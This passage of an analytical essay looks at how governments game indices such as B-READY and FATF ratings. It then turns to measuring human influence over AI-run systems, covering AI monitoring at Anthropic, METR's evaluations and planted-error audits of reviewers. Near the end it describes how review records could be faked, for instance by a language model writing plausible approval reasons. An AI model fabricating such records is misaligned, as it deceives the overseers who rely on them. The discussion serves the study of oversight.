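The early results support the decision to score practice separately. MyJoyOnline's *Implementation gaps hinder business climate in 50 economies* (2024) reported that nearly all of the 50 economies in the 2024 edition scored higher on rules than on public services. In 2025, the average score for operational efficiency was 10 per cent lower than the average for rules, according to Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*. The weakest area varies by topic. For business location, which includes property transfers and building permits, the World Bank's *B-READY 2025 data* showed public services far below both rules and efficiency.

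The size of these gaps depends partly on how the Bank sets its scales. If it set a higher standard for laws and a lower one for services, the gaps would shrink even if no firm's experience changed. Comparing countries on the same pillar is therefore safer than comparing one country's pillars with each other.

Rewmi reports that Rwanda scored 72.54 for rules, 71.47 for operational efficiency and 59.81 for public services, and ranked first among the 29 African countries covered. Its efficiency score would probably have been much lower if its reforms had changed only the law, which casts some doubt on the suspicion that its rise in Doing Business existed mainly on paper. But the surveys leave out unregistered firms, and experts supply part of the efficiency data. The result also does not show that Rwanda's earlier reforms caused its present performance.

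A better test would follow a country before and after it changed a law, but this is possible for few countries so far. The World Bank surveys about a third of them each year, so a reform may take three years to show up. According to the Bank, the first complete cycle, covering 164 economies, runs from 2023 to 2026. The index has also changed between editions. The World Bank's *Development of B-READY Project* says that after the first round the Bank added indicators and dropped others, for example because answers hardly varied or few experts knew enough to reply. Such changes are sensible in a new index, but they mean that a higher score in the second edition may not reflect reform.

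The World Bank intended to finish the rollout with the third edition. *Business Ready 2025* describes itself as an interim report, with a full edition to follow in 2026. According to Mint's *Ease of doing business* (2026), that edition was expected in September and would include India for the first time. But the Bank's website still lists the 2025 edition as the latest, and the 2026 edition does not appear to have come out.

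India will be a good test of the new design. Mint reports that entrepreneurs can now register a company and enrol it for tax within a week, but that the courts have 50 million pending cases, a backlog that has grown by roughly 80 per cent in a decade. A 2015 law was supposed to get commercial disputes decided within a year, but states have applied it unevenly. Business Ready scores how efficiently disputes are resolved separately from the law, so India's slow courts should lower its score even if its legislation scores well.

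### Rankings made by others

The Bank does not calculate a total score for each country. It publishes scores for the pillars and topics and sorts countries into five equal groups on each, with about 20 countries per group in the 2025 edition. A small rise in score does not move a country in the middle of a group into a higher one, though a country just below a boundary may need only a fraction of a point to move up. The Bank has not ruled out calculating a total, since its methodology page mentions "potentially a set of aggregate scores".

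Journalists and officials produced rankings anyway. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey* reported for Reuters in 2024 that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore had taken the top spots in the three pillars. Four weeks after the 2025 edition appeared, the head of the Philippine agency for cutting red tape welcomed his country's place as 53rd of 101 and said it showed the country could stay competitive, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). Rewmi's African ranking shows how easily anyone can do this, since its "global score" for Rwanda, 67.94, is exactly the average of the country's three pillar scores.

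Without an official total, governments can also pick the result that suits them. Azerbaijan's central bank told the state news agency that the country had come first of 101 in financial services (AZERTAC, *Azerbaijan Tops Financial Services Category in World Bank Business Ready Assessment*, 2025). Trend's Azerbaijani report *Азербайджан вошел в число лучших стран мира по эффективности интернет-услуг* led with a fifth place for the efficiency of internet services, although the country ranked 25th for utilities as a whole.

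Such choices are easy when an index has ten topics. Suppose a country is equally likely to land in any of five groups on each topic, and the topics are unrelated. Its chance of reaching the top group on at least one topic is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Real topics are related, so the true figure is lower, but many ordinary countries will still have a top-group result to publicise.

Russian officials claimed a high ranking before the Bank's assessment. In August 2026, ПРАЙМ's *Россия входит в двадцатку лучших стран мира по инвестклимату, заявили в АСИ* (2026) quoted the head of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a state-backed investment promotion body, as saying that Russia was among the world's top 20 for investment climate. A month later, ПРАЙМ's *Россия стала лидером в рейтинге B-Ready по качеству госинфраструктуры* (2026) announced that Russia led the Business Ready ranking for the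 quality of state infrastructure. The headline presented this as an official result, but it came from a self-assessment that used the Bank's method and placed Russia 13th of 102 countries overall.

China is also paying attention, and a Shanghai government website hosts a copy of the Bank's methodology handbook. None of this is evidence of gaming, since officials may study the method to find real problems, and Azerbaijan may have excellent financial services. But governments are again treating the scores as something to win, which is how the competition over Doing Business began.

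### Is it a new index?

Some critics think the Bank has only given Doing Business a new name. The subtitle of the Oakland Institute's *Be Ready to Further Corporate Exploitation* says the Bank "Resuscitates Defunct Doing Business Project". Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready Project* (2024) objects to a "private-sector first" agenda. The group, which monitors the World Bank and the IMF, says the Bank ignored concerns that 360 organisations, trade unions and individuals had raised about the old method in 2021.

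This criticism is mainly about what the index rewards. Better data security does not address it, because an index built on unmanipulated data can still encourage harmful policies. Asia Times reports past complaints that Doing Business encouraged a "race to the bottom" in regulation and rewarded symbolic legal reforms.

The Bank changed what it rewards. Business Ready gives some points for rules that make life easier for firms and others for rules that benefit society, such as those that support workers' welfare, competition and environmental protection. Its labour indicators draw on international labour standards. It gives no points for rules whose effects it considers ambiguous, such as restrictions on firing, which protect people in formal jobs but may keep others out of work. People who value job security will disagree with that choice, however carefully the Bank collects its data.

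The charge of rebranding is only partly fair. The same department of the Bank produces the index, many topics are similar, and the section on starting a business still depends on experts and a standard firm. But the large surveys of firms, the separate scores for practice and the labour standards are substantial changes.

### Two ratings for money-laundering controls

The FATF, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, rates countries but does not rank them. It can put a country on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring, which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business there. Since 2013 its method has produced two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, assessors compare a country's laws and institutions with 40 recommendations and rate it on each, from non-compliant to compliant. For effectiveness, they rate, from low to high, how well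 it achieves 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers and confiscating criminals' profits. The assessors are mostly officials from other countries, who visit and ask for evidence such as statistics and completed cases.

The gap between legal compliance and effectiveness is wide. The task force's 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, which covered 120 jurisdictions, found that 76 per cent had satisfactorily put the recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent had only low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. While 52 per cent had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, only 9 per cent met the standard for effectiveness in this area.

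The task force's rules may have widened this gap. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country that amended its laws could ask for a better compliance rating within a few years, but it generally had to wait for another full evaluation to improve its effectiveness ratings. Some countries may therefore have been doing better in practice than their ratings showed. The 2022 figures predate the new round of evaluations, which began in 2024.

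Keeping the ratings separate limits what a country can gain from reforms that exist only on paper. In the earlier round, poor effectiveness alone could lead to a review for the grey list, for example if a country rated low on six of the 11 outcomes. Governments could still try to game those ratings by opening many small cases before a visit. Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness: assessing outcomes or ticking boxes?* (2018) that the task force's "outcomes" often measure activity rather than reductions in crime. There is little systematic evidence that countries have learned to exploit this, and the low ratings suggest that few have succeeded. The third route, pressing the producer, is a more obvious danger because member governments discuss the draft evaluations and can agree to change a rating.

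Pressure to comply has also harmed charities. One of the 40 recommendations covers terrorists' abuse of non-profit organisations. In December 2020, after a critical evaluation, Turkey passed a law nominally about the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It also let the interior minister suspend association board members facing prosecution for certain crimes, including terrorist financing. In 2021, Amnesty International accused the government of exploiting the evaluation to target civil society.

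The task force put Turkey on the grey list that October anyway, and in 2023 it revised the recommendation to stress that measures should be proportionate and not unduly disrupt legitimate charities. The harm came from powers that officials could use, so Turkey's law was not a paper reform. Scoring practice does not prevent such harm, and could make it worse if assessors counted every action against a charity as effective enforcement.

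### What each safeguard costs

Together with the indices in earlier cases, Business Ready and the FATF's ratings make it possible to compare the main safeguards:

| Safeguard | Route it narrows | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying the people affected | Changing only the measured rule; influencing a few experts | Expensive, infrequent, and misses unregistered firms | Firm surveys exposed the gap between legal and actual waits in Doing Business, but nobody has shown that they reduce gaming |
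| Scoring practice separately | Changing only the measured rule | Requires fieldwork or judgement, and real reforms take longer to show | Business Ready and the FATF both found weaker practice than law |
| Using several independent sources | Influencing the data sources; pressing the producer | Older data, and errors that sources may share | The World Bank's governance scores hardly change when it drops one source |
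| Publishing the data | Pressing the producer | Must protect respondents' identities; lets others compile rankings | Outsiders used published data to question Chile's and India's ranks, but staff revealed the altered figures |
| Publishing no overall rank | Weakens the motive for every route | Less publicity for reform | Others compiled rankings within weeks |
| Separating scores from paid advice | Pressing the producer | Lost income and less contact with reformers | Doing Business staff said that a partial separation had not removed conflicts of interest |

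The strongest case is for surveying the people affected, because a government then gets little credit for changing a rule that officials ignore. Surveys work best where people can speak freely, since a manager may hide bribes even from a private contractor if he thinks officials will see his answers. Surveying unregistered firms too would cover people the present index misses, but the World Bank's *Business Ready Q&A* says that this would be prohibitively expensive and that no established method exists.

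Publishing detailed data lets outsiders catch errors, but it weakens another safeguard, the Bank's decision to leave out a ranking, because any newspaper can average the scores and produce one. An unofficial rank may carry less weight with investors and ministers, which would reduce both the incentive to game it and the pressure for reform. V-Dem has a different problem with openness because it publishes its experts' individual answers but withholds their names to protect them.

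The separation of scoring from paid advice is the least complete of the changes at the Bank. In Ghana, Bank staff and senior officials met to discuss the country's Business Ready results and find solutions. MyJoyOnline reported those results as 72 per cent for financial services and 34 for market competition. Nothing suggests that Ghana paid for a better score, and a country with a weak result can reasonably ask the Bank for help. But if the country's score later rises, the Bank will again be reporting the success of its own advice, which only an outsider could confirm independently.

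None of these safeguards prevents the fourth route, in which a government discredits an index and replaces it with a friendlier one. Good data make an unwelcome score harder to dismiss, but a government can still announce its own. Russia used the Bank's method and name for its self-assessment, but not the Bank's data collection. If the Bank's own assessment covers Russia, it will be possible to compare the two results.

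## A ranking of human influence over systems run by AI

No established index seems to rank governments or companies by how much influence people keep over systems run by artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers have begun to propose measures for one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for tracking this influence. It argues that economies, states and culture serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems took over most of this work, firms and governments could ignore people more easily, much as governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes.

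This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies would hand over decisions because their competitors did, and those that profited could lobby against limits on AI. Parts of the argument are uncertain, since voters might insist on keeping people in charge of important decisions and governments might enforce it. But Kulveit and colleagues think elections and oversight boards could survive while losing their effect, in which case a de jure measure would show no decline.

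### The measures and who checks them

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. For culture, they suggest tracking the share of popular content that people create. For governments, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security.

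They also ask how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Figures on AI use do not show the difference. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any influence that matters.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website based on the idea of gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators for the economy, culture and society, along with related news. Its makers choose the indicators, and the site describes no outside review.

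The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would compare the power that technology companies, governments, academics and civil society have over one another. Its designers want experts from all four groups to agree on the indicators and data sources through repeated rounds of questions. The groups being measured would therefore help design the index, and a team drawn from them would keep it up to date. The index would show which people hold power over AI, but not whether people as a whole are losing it.

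*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for a narrower subject, the automation of AI research. They include the share of research spending that goes to capital and measures of whether human oversight can keep up as research accelerates. AI companies would have to supply much of this information.

One of those companies, Anthropic, already publishes a figure of this kind. In September 2026 it announced that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" refers to AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

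Anthropic supplied the data from its own records, including messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The 26% figure also does not measure how well people supervise the work Claude leads.

Some outside checking has begun. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a broader question than whether the 26 per cent is right. Anthropic gave METR private evidence but kept the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about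 risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot examine most of the evidence behind this second opinion.

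Researchers can avoid this dependence by collecting data from users. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) describes the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 chatbot conversations that about 5,000 people had agreed to share. The project found that the filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would remove 48 per cent of this material, including a disproportionate share of personal and sensitive use. A company can therefore publish accurate figures that leave out much of what people do with its product.

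### How companies and governments have responded to AI rankings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. Its producers, academics at Stanford and other universities, wanted to encourage disclosure as well as measure it, as they explained in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Six companies appear in all three editions:

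| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

For the 2024 edition, the producers asked companies to submit reports on themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise. This was not gaming, because a company that publishes a fact to earn a point has become more transparent.

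The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The average for all companies dropped by 17 points, but for the same six companies it dropped by 11, so part of the decline came from a change in which companies were on the list. The producers had also rewritten the indicators, which may explain more of the decline. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

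Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find themselves. Five of the largest developers ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. Over the editions of December 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, OpenAI rose from D+ to C and then C+, and Google DeepMind rose from D+ to C− and then C. Anthropic rose from C to C+ and Meta from F to D in the second edition, and both kept those grades in the third. The indicators and the panel changed between editions, so the higher grades are weak evidence that the companies' practices became safer.

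Google DeepMind told the Guardian in 2025 that the index did not capture all its safety work, which may well be true. When Reuters asked about the December grades, xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automatic response.

The Government AI Readiness Index, produced by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, is easier for governments to game. In the 2023 edition, a country received full marks for "vision" if it had published a national AI strategy, whether or not anyone carried it out. Vision was one of four equally weighted parts of the government score, which made up a third of the total, so a strategy was worth about 8.3 points out of 100.

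Unlike governments, which want to look well governed, companies selling AI agents may even prefer a low rank for human influence, because they may want customers to know how little supervision the agents need. METR also estimates how long a task AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time it would take a skilled person. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other on this measure and that investors study it closely.

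### An invented index with three inputs

Suppose a producer ranks ministries that use AI to decide benefit claims. The score is the average of three inputs, each worth up to 100 points:

1. whether the law requires a person to sign off every decision (0 or 100);
2. the percentage of decisions that the ministry reports people reviewed; and
3. the percentage of all decisions that reviewers reversed, which auditors confirm. Each percentage point earns 20 points, up to the maximum of 100.

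Ministry A decides 100,000 claims a year. At first there is no sign-off law, and its officials check a random 5,000 decisions for 20 minutes each and reverse 100, or 0.1 per cent of all decisions. The government then makes sign-off compulsory. Officials now spend 20 seconds on each of the 100,000 decisions and again reverse 100.

Ministry B also decides 100,000 claims. It has no such law, but its officials spend 20 minutes on each of the 30,000 most doubtful decisions and reverse 4,000 of them.

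| Ministry | Law | Reported review | Audited reversals | Score | Hours spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the law | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2.3 | 1,667 |
| A, after the law | 100 | 100 | 2 | 67.3 | 556 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 80 | 36.7 | 10,000 |

Ministry A overtakes B while spending a third as much time on review as before. Its original random check found errors in 2 per cent of decisions, so about 2,000 of the 100,000 are probably wrong. The brief sign-offs catch only 100 of these, which leaves claimants no better off. The ministry has gamed the index even though every figure in the table is true and the auditors have done their job.

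The producer could give reversals more weight, but B would overtake A only if reversals counted for more than 52 per cent of the score. Ministries would then have a reason to reverse correct decisions, or to count trivial corrections as reversals.

The index also depends on what counts as review. Anthropic has said publicly that an automatic monitor screens every action its AI agents take on its main internal platform before they carry it out. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach people. Anthropic could truthfully report that it reviews 100 per cent of actions on the platform. It published both figures, but a ministry trying to raise its score could publish only the higher one.

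### How often officials overrule computers

The near-zero reversal rate in the example is realistic. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Officials could change a person's profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. On the invented index, that rate would earn about 12 points out of 100 for reversals. Critics blamed officials' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government ended it the following year.

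Officials elsewhere have disagreed with computers more often. Spanish police, who use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to victims of domestic violence, have accepted its risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers found that child-welfare staff disagreed with an algorithm's risk scores about a third of the time. The rates are not directly comparable, because the Allegheny staff used the score as one of several kinds of evidence when deciding whether to investigate. But the difference suggests that officials' formal power to overrule a computer is a poor predictor of how often they will use it.

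### What the four routes predict

The easiest way for governments to raise their score is to change only the rule being measured. Uganda scored far better for its anti-corruption laws than for enforcing them, and a law requiring officials to sign off on AI decisions would be just as easy to pass and neglect. If a ranking rewarded such laws, many countries would probably adopt them within a few years, while their officials spent the same amount of time or less on each decision.

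Officials would also face pressure to work quickly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more of it. Requiring careful review of everything would remove much of the advantage of using AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies may have strong economic incentives to hand authority to AI regardless of the law.

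Companies could influence the data sources more easily than governments have. A World Bank official suspected Azerbaijan of coaching the contributors to Doing Business, though his staff largely rejected this. An AI company holds the records itself and decides how to classify them, so it does not need to coach anyone. If it had to report the share of its work that AI "leads", it could move borderline tasks into a lower category, or leave out a department where people were little involved. The transparency index suggests that companies would also disclose selectively. Outright falsification is less likely, since staff could report it, but the World Bank's employees took years to report the altered data.

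Companies would probably press the ranking's producer by controlling access to their work, whereas China's influence on Doing Business came from its importance as a World Bank shareholder. METR does not take money from the main AI companies, but The Indian Express reports that they give it free computing credits, and it can study their internal work only with their permission. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to soften its findings. METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that evaluators don't always do so, though Anthropic had also publicly committed to outside evaluation. The prediction would be better supported if companies began replacing critical evaluators with friendlier ones, as Azerbaijan did with election observers.

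Companies could also discredit an index and replace it. India's government disputed foreign democracy ratings, and an economic adviser called for Indian alternatives. AI companies already publish their own measures. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and publishes results from the company's internal data. The post offers the measure as a contribution to shared safety standards, and no accepted ranking exists for it to displace, so this is not gaming. But if a ranking of human influence appeared, companies with poor results would already have other measures to cite, most of them measures of what AI can do.

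Of these predictions, the one about sign-off laws has the most support, because paper reforms appeared in several unrelated indices and the Polish system shows that officials with a formal power to intervene may hardly use it. The one about discrediting an index is the least certain, because companies may ignore a ranking that their customers and investors don't care about.

### Where the comparison could fail

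An auditor can examine AI decisions far more closely than a researcher can examine bribery. A computer system can record each decision, the information it used, and when a person opened and approved the file. In the invented example, an auditor could see at once from these records that officials spent 20 seconds on each claim. Olken had to dig holes in Indonesian roads to measure the missing gravel, whereas an auditor with the right access could check thousands of decisions in a day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If this became normal, gaming might be harder than in any of the governance indices.

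But an organisation can also easily fabricate records of review. A language model could write a different plausible reason for each of 100,000 approvals, and a simple program could keep each file open for 20 minutes while nobody read it. Records deter such fabrication only if the organisation being scored cannot edit them unnoticed, the way World Bank staff could edit the Doing Business data.

Companies also differ from states in ways that make a ranking both harder and easier to game. A regulator can order a company to hand over its records and fine it for lying, but no index producer could do this to China. A company has no vote on the producer's budget and cannot pass a law to raise its own score. But it can withhold information on the grounds that competitors would use it, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. Because there are only a few leading developers, one company's refusal could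 leave a large gap in the ranking.

The most difficult problem is that a low reversal rate may mean that the AI makes good decisions. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, then:

reversal rate = share reviewed × share of decisions that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers catch

Three very different ministries can therefore report the same rate:

| Ministry | Decisions reviewed | Decisions that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Reversal rate |
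|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check of a small sample | 5% | 2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Brief sign-off of everything | 100% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Accurate AI and careful review | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

An index that rewarded reversals would penalise the third ministry for having a reliable system. Auditors need to know how many errors reviewers catch to distinguish the third ministry from the second. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending reviewers cases they should flag and counting how many they miss. If auditors planted 200 wrong decisions, careful reviewers would catch nearly all, while officials who spent 20 seconds on each file would catch about ten.

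Something similar happened by accident in Allegheny County, where a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. Researchers later found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. People can therefore notice a computer's mistakes if they have other information and the freedom to act on it.

A test that uses planted errors is harder to game than a count of sign-offs, but officials may learn to recognise the errors. A reply to the post adds that the test favours failures that are easy to anticipate, and that an institution may fail to act on an error that a reviewer has found, for example because it fears legal liability. The test also covers only individual decisions. If ministers relied on AI to write the rules for benefits, officials could catch every planted error in benefit claims and still have no say in who qualifies.
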